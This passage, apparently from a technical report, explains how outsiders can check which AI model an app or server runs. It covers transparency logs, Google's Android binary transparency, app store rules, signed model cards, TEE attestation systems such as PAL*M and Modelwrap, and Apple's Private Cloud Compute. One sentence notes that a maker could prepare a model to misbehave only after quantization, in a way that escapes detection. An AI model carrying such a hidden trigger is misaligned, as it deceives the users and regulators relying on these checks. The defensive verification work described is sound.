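The operator of a transparency log signs the root of the log's Merkle tree and publishes it as a "checkpoint". A short series of hashes, like the one for block C of Larkpad's model, can then prove that an entry is present. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) also describes a proof that nothing was removed.

Suppose a log has four entries and a checker has saved its root, a97d (the hashes are again made up). The operator then adds two entries.

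1. The operator hashes entries 5 and 6, joins the results and hashes them again, which gives 2f60.
2. Joining a97d and 2f60 and hashing the result gives the new root, 8b13.
3. The operator sends 2f60 and 8b13 to the checker.
4. The checker joins the saved a97d to 2f60, hashes the result and confirms that it is 8b13.

If the operator had changed or deleted any of the first four entries, their root would no longer be a97d and the last step would fail. Most logs don't divide as neatly as this one, so the proof usually needs more hashes.

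Google once added a test entry, number 39, to an older log by mistake. It says that it cannot delete the entry and that this proves nobody can hide a malicious one. Strictly speaking, Google could delete it, but anyone who had saved an earlier checkpoint could detect the deletion.

The proof doesn't stop an operator who can tell checkers apart from keeping two logs and showing a different one to each. The operator would then have to keep up the deception indefinitely, since every later checkpoint must be consistent with what the victim has already seen. Two people who were shown different logs would discover the deception by comparing checkpoints, but *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that phones and browsers can't practically make these comparisons among themselves. It proposes "witnesses", independent parties that follow the log on everyone's behalf. Witnesses can prevent this kind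 of deception instead of only exposing it later.

### Google's log of Android apps

Google has published a log of the system software for its Pixel phones since 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. In 2026 it extended this practice, which it calls binary transparency, to its own Android apps. Google promised in *Evolving Verifiable Trust* to log every production app it releases after 1 May 2026. It made the same promise for Mainline modules, the parts of Android that it can update without replacing the whole system.

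Google already signed all this software, but it argues that a signature shows who built a file, not whether the company meant to release it. A rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key could produce a validly signed app, and an internal test build may also have a valid signature. Google therefore calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent".

Each entry has four fields:

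- the SHA-256 hash of the whole app file, which on Android is called an APK
- the type of hash, written as "SHA256(APK)"
- the app's package name, which identifies it to Android
- its version number.

Google gives a worked example for Google Play services, a background app that many other apps depend on. The check goes as follows.

1. The phone's owner turns on a developer setting called USB debugging and connects the phone to a computer.
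2. A command lists the app's files. In Google's example there are eleven, a base file and ten "splits" that contain extra parts, such as text in the owner's language.
3. The owner copies the files to the computer and reads the package name and version number from them. Here they are com.google.android.gms and 260834035.
4. The owner hashes each file. The base file's hash begins with 66aa2d7b.
5. The owner puts the four fields for the base file into a text file, one on each line.
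6. Google's verifier program looks for a matching entry in the log and reports success or failure.

The owner then has to repeat the last two steps for the other ten files. Google also supplies a script that checks every app on the phone in one run. None of this is difficult for a programmer, but few other people are likely to do it.

A check can fail for innocent reasons. Apps that Google last updated before May 2026 aren't in the log. Google also replaced the log's first version, which then had 1,797,152 entries, in the third quarter of 2026, so a person with an older app may have to look in the archived version. Google has kept that version online and published its final root.

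Google's log contains hashes but not the apps themselves, so someone who saw an unfamiliar hash there would have to find the file elsewhere. *Contour* (2017), a design for a similar system, requires the log's operator to make the files available as well, so that independent monitors can test them for malware. Someone watching Google's log might also not recognize a hash as unusual, because the eleven files of Google Play services share a package name and version number, and the entries don't show which part of the app each file is.

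Coverage also depends on the phone. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* lists only modules that Google offers as updates. It leaves out pre-installed modules because the Pixel log already covers them, but that log is little help to someone with a Samsung phone.

### Does the log cover Gemini Nano?

A hash of an app file covers everything inside it, so if Google packed a model into one of its apps, the log would cover the weights too. But Google delivers Gemini Nano separately from AICore, the Android service that runs it. AICore has no direct internet access. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, it downloads models through Private Compute Services, a separate app whose code is public. An owner who finds AICore's app file in the log has therefore checked the program that runs the model, but not the model.

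Google designed this route mainly to let outsiders check what leaves the phone. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google removed internet access from features that handle private data, such as suggested replies to messages. Private Compute Services then gave those features a few limited ways to reach the network, one of which could only download "pre-specified global ML models". This helps protect privacy by restricting what an AI feature can send out, but an outsider still can't tell which weights the feature downloaded.

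A newer function called Protected Download could help with that. Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021), the public code project, describes it as a way to download resources with support for checking them against a transparency log, to ensure that they are Google's official ones. If Google used this for Gemini Nano, a phone could automatically refuse any weights that weren't in the log.

Public descriptions don't make clear whether a phone checks Gemini Nano against a log, or whether anyone outside Google could look up the entry. The project's description names no models for Protected Download, and it mentions "updated ML models" as something that the ordinary download function fetches. It also gives no address where an outsider could read the log's entries. The logs that Google documents for public checking cover apps, Mainline modules and Pixel system software. Google's *Android’s Agentic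 Future* says that "key parts" of the company's AI security architecture are "binary transparent", which could mean the weights or only the software around them.

Google could probably add weights to its public log without redesigning it, since the second field of each entry already shows what kind of file was hashed. The log would need many entries, because Gemini Nano comes in several generations and sizes. It would also need separate entries for adapters, because Google adapts the model to particular apps with LoRA blocks, a common type of adapter (Zhang and Couque, 2024, *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*).

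A log entry for an app also covers its model indirectly if the app's own file contains the model's hash and the app loads only the model that matches it. A new model would then require a new version of the app. Someone would have to read the app's code to confirm that it enforces this rule. This method would work for AICore or Larkpad. It would not work if the app only checked who had signed the model, because the signer could then replace the model without changing the app.

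An Android app can currently look up which version of Gemini Nano is on the phone, but an outsider can't check a model file against a version name. Even published hashes wouldn't always be enough to identify which model produced a given answer. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, a phone that is updating a model keeps both the old and new versions for up to three days, so an owner who could hash the files might find two official ones.

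### What Apple and Microsoft publish

Apple tells developers which versions of its on-device model go with which system releases, but it doesn't appear to publish hashes of the weights or a log of model releases. In some ways, outsiders can check more about Private Cloud Compute, the Apple servers that handle requests too demanding for the phone. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), an audit of public documents, lists public measurements of the server software, an environment where researchers can inspect it, and an independent examination of how Apple sets up the machines.

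Microsoft is more specific about versions. Its Copilot+ PCs come with a small language model called Phi Silica, and in 2025 Microsoft was publishing a support note for each update, with separate notes for different makes of processor. Each note gave a version number that owners could look for in Windows' update history. This is a better record than most phone users get, and it would help a regulator work out which version a computer probably had in March. But the regulator would still have to trust Microsoft that the version number, like the model's name, is accurate.

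Apple, Google and Microsoft all sign their system updates, so a device can reject an update from someone else.

Chung and Badhe, who work for Google, also tried to score how well the companies account for changes to their AI features. Their audit was mainly about privacy, but this part applies to model updates too. A feature could reach level 1 on a scale from 0 to 3 if the company named someone responsible for it or made a specific promise to review changes or handle complaints. Private Cloud Compute and Microsoft's Recall, which saves and searches snapshots of the user's screen, both reached level 1. The documents weren't sufficient to score Apple's on-device model or AICore. AICore was a close call, and was the only one of 20 scores on which one author and a colleague disagreed when they first scored the features separately. The author had given it a 1.

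An undetermined score means there was too little public evidence to judge, and Apple and Google may still review every model update carefully in private. The audit used the 2025 version of Apple's system, so it doesn't cover the changes in iOS 27.

### Google runs the log of its own apps

The strongest argument for Google's log is that it makes secret, targeted updates much harder. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek, a member of the Google team behind the project, gives the example of a court secretly ordering a company to send one person a modified app. An insider might try the same thing. Either the modified app is in the log, which leaves a permanent public record, or it is missing, which the victim can discover by checking. davek writes that no other consumer operating system has gone this far.

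Google also argues that the log protects against some of its own employees. Google adds log entries in a separate process from signing, so someone who stole the signing key would still have to get their app into the log. Billy Lau, a security engineer at Google, told Help Net Security that the company separates writing code from building and signing it, and that no one can publish an app alone.

These safeguards do less to protect users from Google's own decisions, or from orders that Google obeys. Google writes the apps, signs them and runs the log. It also supplies the program most people would use to check an entry. The log's mathematical protections work against Google only if people outside the company save checkpoints and compare them.

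This is why witnesses matter, but Google's statements about them conflict. davek describes the log as "independently witnessed", while Google says on its developer site that it plans to connect the log to a public network of witnesses and meanwhile encourages outsiders to monitor it. The developer site is probably more reliable, since it is the technical documentation. If so, Google's claim that not even Google can change released software without a public record is somewhat premature. The log is still useful because Google can't know who has saved an old checkpoint, which makes rewriting the log risky. The checking program's code is also public, so a sceptic can read it or write another one.

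Even with witnesses, an entry would show only that Google meant to release a file. If the log covered Gemini Nano, a regulator could confirm that a phone had received an official version and not one made specifically for that phone's owner. The entry would not show how Google had trained or tested the model.

Some developers go further than Google does. davek points to the messaging app Signal, which publishes its source code and lets people check that the Android app they installed was built from it. According to davek, Apple makes this check impossible for iPhone apps.

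### What the app stores require

Google's log doesn't cover apps like Larkpad, although Lau said Google was working to extend it to other developers. For now, Larkpad's users mostly depend on the store's rules.

Both Apple's App Review Guidelines and Google Play's policies require developers to describe their apps accurately. If Larkpad's developer advertised a model with 4 billion parameters and shipped one with 3 billion, the listing would probably break these rules. But neither store appears to require developers to name the model they use, or to prove the claim if they name one. A reviewer would need some reason to suspect the listing before enforcing the rules against it.

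The app stores' rules specifically about AI cover data sharing and offensive output, not which model an app runs. Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to tell users where they share personal data with third parties, explicitly including third-party AI, and to get permission first. Larkpad would have to do this if it sent notes to another company's cloud model, but not if it swapped one local model for another. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. These reports could alert the developer to a model that produces offensive output, but not to one that is smaller than expected.

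Both stores are much stricter about downloaded code. Apple prohibits apps from downloading code that adds or changes features. Google Play prohibits apps from downloading executable code from outside Google Play, except for some code that runs in an interpreter. Without rules like these, a developer could get a harmless app approved and then replace it.

A file of weights usually falls outside these rules because it is data that the app's existing code reads. Larkpad can therefore download its 2 GB model after installation and replace it with a different one next month. Exempting weights makes sense for security, since weights alone normally can't do anything on a phone that the app's code couldn't already do. But it makes less sense if review is meant to show how an app will behave, because new weights could make Larkpad leave things out of summaries or give medical advice without any change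 to the reviewed code. Apple also bans hidden features, which might cover an extreme change but probably not a slightly worse summarizer.

Developers can also have the store deliver the model. Google Play offers "AI packs" for this, and Apple can host an app's large files as "asset packs". The store company then has a copy of the weights and could publish a hash of them, or at least save one in case of a dispute. This looks like the easiest improvement for the stores to make. The hash would show which weights the developer had supplied on a given date, but not where they came from.

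The stores have practical reasons not to demand proof of a model's identity. Most apps ship quantized or fine-tuned files that don't match any published hash, so a reviewer would need the developer's original files and hours of work to check one claim. The developer could then update the model the following week, which would make the check out of date.

Google will also soon require more information about who developers are. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source, with a side door*, reports that Google's verification program will expand worldwide in January 2027 and will also cover apps from outside Google Play, with an alternative route for experienced users. According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the program, developers must pay a fee, agree to Google's terms, and provide government identification, evidence of their signing key and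 the identifiers of their apps. None of these requirements concerns the AI model an app runs. Verification could help a regulator find the developer behind a false claim once somebody has shown that the claim is false.

### How accurate are the labels that developers write?

A store could add a field to each listing for developers to name the app's AI model. Privacy labels, which Apple introduced in 2020 and Google Play in 2022, give some idea of how well that would work, because developers also fill those in themselves. They state what data their apps collect. Data processed only on the device generally doesn't count as collected, so a label with no collected data is the closest thing in the store to a statement that an app's AI runs locally.

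Researchers have repeatedly found these labels unreliable. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 81% of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented their data practices in Google Play's labels. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) summarizes several other comparisons, which found that Apple's labels often list less data than the same apps' privacy policies, that the labels for iPhone and Android apps are frequently inconsistent, and that some apps that claim to collect no data contain tracking software and show tracking behavior.

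*AVP-Inspect* (2026) found similar problems in apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. In 1,127 instances, an app collected a type of data without a corresponding label. These made up 63.1% of the label violations found. Other apps collected data even though they were labeled as not collecting it.

Not all of this is dishonest. Some Android developers declare more data than they collect, which gains them nothing. *PrivPRISM* also cites evidence that developers struggle with Google's abstract definitions and lack tools to find out what their apps collect. In the headset study, direct contradictions were much more common for data collected by other companies' software inside the apps than for data the developers collected themselves, apparently because developers did not always know what the added software did.

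A label for the model might be more accurate than that, at least at first. A developer normally knows which model they chose, and naming it is simpler than fully describing data collection. But a developer who gets AI features from another company's software could easily name the wrong model, or fail to notice when that company changes it. Apps that use a system model would need a label that varied by phone and changed with each update.

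False model labels would also be harder to catch than false privacy labels. Researchers can show that a privacy label is wrong by recording what an app sends over the network, but an app that runs the wrong local model might produce normal network traffic.

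## Can a model card be signed and checked?

A model card tells people much more than an app store label, but the developer usually writes both. Signing the card is easy, but how much the signature helps a reader depends on what the developer signed and where the card's numbers came from.

Suppose Larkpad's model card claims that the developer fine-tuned a named base model, that the training data was 40,000 notes whose writers had agreed to this use, and that the model's summaries kept 91% of the important facts in a test on 500 other notes. A "signed model card" could be a document signed by its author, one tied to particular weights by their hash, or one whose claims trusted hardware has measured.

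### Signing the document

If the developer only signed the card, readers would know that the developer made these claims and that nobody had changed them since. They wouldn't know which model the claims describe, so the developer could leave the same card up after replacing the model. CoSAI recommends treating every signed statement as a claim by a particular person or company. Readers decide whether they trust the signer, and if a claim turns out to be false, they then trust that signer less. This probably works better for a large company with a reputation to lose than for an unknown developer.

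Adding the hash of the weights ties the card to one model. Anyone with a copy of Larkpad's 2 GB file could then confirm that the card describes that file and not the 8 GB fine-tune it came from. But the card's score could still come from a test of the 8 GB version.

OMS, the signing format for model files, already allows signed model cards, because a card in the model's folder goes on the signed list with the other files. NVIDIA describes its model signing as covering documentation and datasets too. CoSAI suggests that a developer could also add the card to the signed statement as a new field. Ali6x1000 (2025) proposed code for the signing tool that would add details such as the licence, authors and carbon footprint to the statement. The code would check that the carbon figure is a number, but not whether it is accurate.

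With either method, correcting a typo in the card means signing the model again. A separate signed card that contained the model's hash would be easier to correct.

To make the score itself checkable, the developer could run the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware would then sign a statement that the model file with a given hash scored, for example, 91% on the test set with a given hash. A reader who trusted the hardware would not have to rely on the developer's claim about the score.

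### How does hardware measure a claim?

Researchers call this "property attestation". *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first general system for producing model cards this way. Hugging Face already offered a simpler alternative, in which a developer sends in a model and a trusted certifier measures it and signs the result. This works only for things the certifier can compute from what it receives, so it can't show how the developer trained the model. It also doesn't work if the developer won't hand over confidential data.

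Larkpad's test would go roughly as follows.

1. The developer asks a machine with a TEE to run the test and sends it a challenge, such as a timestamp, which makes it harder to pass off old evidence as new.
2. The hardware starts an isolated program and records a hash of the program's code.
3. The program loads the model, the tokenizer and the 500 notes into protected memory and hashes them.
4. It runs the test and hashes the score.
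5. The hardware signs the program's hash together with the challenge, the name of the operation and the other hashes.
6. A verifier checks the signature and the challenge. It compares the program's hash with a reference value for a program it trusts, and the hashes of the model and test notes with published ones.

The verifier doesn't have to be online during the test, so the developer can show the same evidence to any number of people. They see only hashes of the model and the notes, so the model and the notes can both stay private.

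Laminator uses Intel SGX, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Laminator has separate programs for describing a dataset, training a model, testing it and producing an answer. Each program writes a fragment of a model card, and the verifier's software combines the fragments. The verifier also has a template of the claims allowed from each program, so it won't accept a claim about the training data from the program that measures accuracy.

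The experiments used models that were tiny by today's standards, with about 12,000 to 15 million parameters, to classify census records, faces and film reviews. Measuring and signing took very little time compared with training, adding 1.4 seconds to the almost 11 hours needed to train the largest face model. The added time was proportionally much greater for single predictions, because the hardware's signature took about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model took less than 1 millisecond to load and make a prediction. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the hardware certify an ordinary signing key once, then using that key to sign each prediction.

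### Can it handle a language model?

Laminator's method doesn't carry over directly to language models, because their training data may not fit in protected memory and they need graphics processors (GPUs), which SGX doesn't cover. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems using Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, and an NVIDIA H100, a server GPU with its own TEE.

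The virtual machine runs ordinary software, including Ubuntu and PyTorch. It has sole use of the GPU, communicates with it over a secure channel and obtains signed evidence of the GPU's configuration. When an operation finishes, the processor adds an authentication code to a report of the measurements. A separate Intel component checks the code and signs the report. The verifier needs reference values from both Intel and NVIDIA.

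Training data that doesn't fit in protected memory stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change it after the program had hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. Training software usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M instead uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

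dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n), keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime.

Suppose three training notes have hashes of 7, 12 and 30 and the prime is 101. The product of the hashes is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101, whatever the order of multiplication. If someone replaced the last note with one whose hash was 31, the remainder would be 79. PAL\*M includes each record's position in its hash, so swapping two notes on the disk also changes the result. The real prime has 2,048 bits, and the method requires the program to read every record exactly once.

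PAL\*M can produce statements about data preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantization, testing, single answers and whole chat sessions. A statement about fine-tuning or quantization contains hashes of the original model, the new model, the tokenizer, the settings, and any adapter or dataset involved. A statement about a chat session covers the model, the tokenizer, the latest question and answer, and the conversation so far.

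Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. The times below come from their experiments. The comparison times are for the same TDX machine without PAL\*M's measurements, so they include any slowdown from TDX itself.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune Gemma 3 4B, data in memory | 325.3 min | 325.6 min | 0.1% |
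| Quantize Llama 3.1 8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Test Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, data on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat with Llama 3.1 8B, 50 questions | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Describe a large text dataset, data on disk | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Run Llama 3.1 8B for a single-answer proof | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The two 13% figures are slightly above 11% even by PAL\*M's own method, which divides the extra time by the new total instead of the original time. The extra time hardly matters for a developer, who would quantize or test a model once per release. It matters more for single answers, where hashing takes about 27 seconds, mostly for the 15 GB model. In the chat session, PAL\*M hashes the model once for all 50 questions.

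The group also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for possible attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. Tamarin confirmed that an attacker who controlled the network and the host machine's software couldn't learn the signing keys, forge an acceptable report or pair an output with the wrong inputs. This held for data in memory and on disk, and for public and private outputs. These results cover only the design, so a bug in the Python code that implements it could still produce a false statement. The mathematical model also treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit.

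### Linking the base model to the file on the phone

Larkpad's developer could use a series of these statements to show where the 2 GB file came from. The hashes here are made up.

| Operation | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | base model b10c, training notes 44d0 | fine-tune f7e2 |
| Quantization | fine-tune f7e2 | shipped file 9a35 |
| Testing | shipped file 9a35, test notes 60ce | 91% |

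A reader can compare b10c with the hash that the base model's publisher posted, and anyone with the shipped file can compute its hash, 9a35. The shared hashes connect the rows. Outsiders can make these checks without seeing the 8 GB fine-tune, but they would need a copy of it to rebuild the quantized file themselves. The last row also shows that the score is for the 4-bit file that users have.

This would still take some work. Chantasantitam and colleagues timed the operations separately and quantized only the Llama model, using a method called AWQ. If Larkpad's developer used a different conversion tool, someone would have to write a measuring script for it and persuade verifiers to trust that script.

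The statements also cover only the file, so they don't show that a phone loaded 9a35 or that 9a35 wrote a particular summary. PAL\*M can connect an answer to a model, but only on a server with the right hardware. Sharif (2026) writes in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that no production system signs each answer to tie it to a model version and its training data. He doesn't cite a survey, but if he is right, public products lack a link from the model to the answer on servers as well as phones.

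Sharif proposes five types of signed record, covering the training data, the weights, any quantization, the deployment and each answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. The deployment record ties a signing key to a particular set of weights and includes evidence from the hardware. That key signs each answer along with a hash of the question. A regulator investigating a disputed answer could follow the records back to the training data.

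The quantization record would list how much each layer's weights changed. An unusually large change might reveal that someone had tampered with the model during conversion. The record probably wouldn't expose a model that its maker had prepared to misbehave after normal quantization, because the rounding errors could look ordinary.

The design also relies on a server, because the signature is sent in the headers of a web response. When Larkpad writes a summary on the phone, there is no web response to carry the signature.

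Sharif's proposal is an individual draft from March 2026, not a standard. Such drafts last at most six months unless their authors update or replace them, and this one was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

### AI bills of materials

A regulator with thousands of apps to examine would need this information in a form that software can read. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, which companies already use to find products that contain faulty code. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. If researchers found a serious fault in Larkpad's base model, a regulator could search these lists for every app built on it, including apps whose developers had renamed their fine-tuned versions.

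In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its first guidance on what an AI bill of materials should contain. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists hashes, licences, the model's lineage, its training properties and the origin of its datasets among the recommended contents. The guidance is voluntary, as TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* notes, and it supplements ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the guidance to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

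OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* (2026) describes CycloneDX, a format for these lists that the standards body Ecma International has ratified. A CycloneDX file can include a whole model card. Rul1an (2026) proposed an example for the CycloneDX documentation with one app, one model, the model's card and the two datasets that the card refers to.

A bill of materials records its author's claims, so even a signed one can name the wrong base model. Sharif objects that CycloneDX and a similar format, SPDX, record a model's lineage without any cryptographic proof of it. Signatures are becoming a normal part of bills of materials, though. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from more than a dozen countries updated their advice on ordinary SBOMs in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new elements include the author's signature, according to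 ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cybersecurity centre.

### A true score on a poor test

Trusted hardware would sign Larkpad's 91% even if the developer had chosen 500 short, tidy notes that any model could summarize. The score would be genuine, but it would be weak evidence of how well the app handles a rambling page of meeting notes. The developer could also run the test several times and publish the best result, unless the verifier could find out about the other attempts. The score would be more useful if an independent organization chose the test set and its hash were published.

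Similarly, hardware can show that the developer trained on the file with the hash 44d0, but not that the people who wrote the training notes had agreed. Laminator leaves such claims to outside certifiers, whose signed certificates can accompany the hardware attestations. Duddu and colleagues also point out that attestation shows that a computation took place, not that it was correct. If a developer trains a model with a privacy-protecting method, the hardware can confirm which program ran, but a bug in that program may make the protection worthless.

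The hardware's evidence also describes the software as it was when it started. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that a flaw in a machine-learning library could let someone change the weights after the program had hashed them. Their system, EVOLVE, monitors a program's writes to memory and records whether anything other than the requested model affected the output. So far they have tested it only on small classifiers running on ordinary processors, where requests with EVOLVE took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for neural networks. EVOLVE can't monitor what happens inside a GPU, so it doesn't yet solve the problem for PAL\*M.

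These checks depend on the companies that make the chips. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes similar evidence for decisions about research funding, notes that the strength of this evidence depends on how well the TEE works, whether the reference values are up to date and how far people trust the maker's attestation service. Someone who obtained a chip's signing key could sign measurements that were never made.

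PAL\*M's security analysis excludes side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing, and physical attacks on the hardware. Excluding physical attacks is a bigger concern here than when a company uses a TEE to protect its data from a cloud provider. Larkpad's developer has the most to gain from a false score, and would have physical access to the server that measured the model if they owned it. Evidence from a rented server in a large data centre would be more convincing, provided the verifier could tell where the server was.

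## How does remote attestation work, and when does it cover the model?

Remote attestation can give someone evidence of what a server is running now, before they send it private notes. A model card signed by trusted hardware, by contrast, describes a file that somebody measured once, perhaps months ago. Remote attestation covers the model only if the system's designers arranged for it to.

### From the chip to a decision

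*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines common names for the parties in remote attestation. It is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document that describes the general design without setting a formal standard. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict, for example by sending or withholding data. The verifier and relying party are often the same party. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce.

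Suppose Larkpad's developer runs a server with a trusted execution environment (TEE) to summarize notes that are too long for the phone. The Larkpad app is both the verifier and the relying party.

1. The chain starts from a root of trust, a component that the app has to trust without further evidence. Here it is code fixed in the processor, along with a signing key that only the processor holds. The manufacturer endorses the key with a certificate.
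2. As the server starts, the fixed code hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Each program's hash is on record before the program runs, so a modified program can't erase the evidence of its own modification.
3. The app sends the server a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
4. The hardware signs the hashes and the challenge together. It also signs a public key whose private half never leaves the TEE.
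5. The app checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with its reference values.
6. If everything matches, the app encrypts the note with the public key and sends it. Otherwise the note stays on the phone.

The challenge rules out old evidence, as in the model-card test. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) explains that without the public key, a server could present valid evidence and then have the phone encrypt the note for another recipient.

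Evidence can also go through a separate verifier. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer might contact an applicant's former employers. In the passport model, the attester first sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result that it can show to many relying parties.

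Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes how the AI company uses both models in an encrypted hosting service. On servers with AMD processors, a program on the customer's side sends a fresh challenge and checks the processor's evidence itself. On Intel servers, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. In both cases, the program doesn't send data if the check fails. Cohere also shows customers a green shield in its app, but warns them not to treat it as proof, because nothing ties the display to the connection that carries their data. A similar badge in a consumer app would have the same problem.

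### Weights usually arrive after the measurement

The hashes in step 2 cover what the server loaded while it was starting. The server usually loads a language model later, when a general-purpose program for running models reads many gigabytes of weights from a disk. The operator could therefore put a different model on the disk without changing these hashes.

An attestation can therefore be accurate and still give no information about the model. Cohere's list of measured components includes firmware, the operating system, the containers that may run and the software on the graphics processor (GPU). It has no separate entry for model weights, so an attestation would cover them only if they were part of another listed component.

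Designers can close this gap by including the weights in the image that the hardware measures at start-up, though the operator then needs a separate image for every model. They can also have an attested program hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the evidence, as PAL\*M does. Or they can attest the expected hash in advance, together with code that reads only weights matching that hash.

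### How Modelwrap ties weights to the evidence

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, uses the third method in a tool called Modelwrap. It works as follows.

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face and checks the files against the site's checksums.
2. It packs them into a read-only disk image, arranged so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same image.
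3. It divides the image into blocks of 4 KB and builds a Merkle tree over them. The root hash is only 32 bytes long.
4. Tinfoil puts the root hash on the kernel command line, a set of instructions that the operating system receives when it starts. The hardware measures this line, so its signed evidence now covers the root hash.
5. When the server's software reads the weights, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks each block against the root hash. If a block doesn't match, the software gets an error instead of the data.

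The hardware takes its measurement before the server reads any weights. The evidence shows that any weights the server later reads from that disk must match the root hash. Tinfoil points out that Android phones have protected their system files this way since 2013.

For a public model, anyone can repeat the first three steps and compare the result with the root hash in the evidence. If the weights are private, users can't tell what is in them, but they can tell whether the weights are the same as last month's. That would answer one question a Larkpad user might have, without the developer having to publish the fine-tune.

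dm-verity stores a 32-byte hash for each 4,096-byte block, which adds about 0.8% to storage, or 16 MB for a model the size of Larkpad's. Preparing a 549 MB model took Tinfoil 5 seconds, and preparing the 554 GB Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80% longer when none of it is already in memory, but this typically happens only once, when the server starts. After the weights reach the GPU's memory, dm-verity no longer checks them or affects speed.

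Tinfoil decided against simply signing the model files, because a file can change after a signature check, whereas dm-verity checks every read.

With Modelwrap, someone still has to examine the attested software to confirm that it loads its model from the protected disk and uses that model to write the answers. Tinfoil lets its customers' software check the evidence on each request, and wrote that it had not seen any other provider offer such a strong guarantee. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the largest consumer systems do appear to promise less about weights.

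### What Apple's servers prove

Apple built Private Cloud Compute for requests that its devices can't handle themselves. According to Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's own device verifies the servers and encrypts a request only to those whose attested measurements match a software release in a public transparency log. Apple also promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or once relevant updates are available if that is sooner.

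Secretly changing the software is difficult because devices would refuse to send anything to a release missing from the log. Mortensen, who founded a company with a competing service, stresses that a log entry doesn't make software trustworthy, because somebody still has to review the software. People also have to trust Apple's supply chain and how Apple creates the servers' keys.

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, reviewers can check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple publishes the source code of some important components and offers up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has also examined Apple's claims about how it prepares the servers. Its report, Apple's *SOC 3* (2025), covers the year to July 2025.

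In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first reverse-engineering study of the system's software on users' devices. They confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the system, but note that researchers can't confirm that the published source code matches the programs Apple runs, because they can't rebuild those programs from source and get identical files.

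The evidence is weaker for weights. Apple says its model files have the same integrity protection as the code, which should prevent unnoticed tampering on a server. However, Apple promised to publish measurements of "all code" but made no similar promise to publish the weights or their hashes. The virtual machine for researchers comes with "demonstration models". ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' documents, lists a chapter in Apple's 2026 security guide on settings and downloaded files used to manage a server after it starts. A start-up measurement alone would not detect a change in such files.

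Dittmar and colleagues needed to know whether the model had changed during their experiments, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026. A device requests a model and adapter by name, but the weights behind those names could change. They repeated some of their earlier questions and got the same results, even though Apple had announced a new model in January. This is reasonable evidence that the model had stayed the same, but a published hash of the weights would have been more direct evidence.

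Their scores on a standard multiple-choice exam were also lower than Apple's when they used the method Apple had described in 2024. They consider whether Apple tested a slightly different model from the one on its servers, but think differences in configuration and setup are more likely to be the main cause. Public attestation evidence doesn't settle whether the models were different.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centres on machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and says it will publish all the programs for inspection. Google Cloud says the two companies designed open-source software for the host machines so outsiders could examine those machines too. Apple introduced the protections gradually during a summer preview, so the earliest requests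 may have had fewer of them.

### What Google's servers prove

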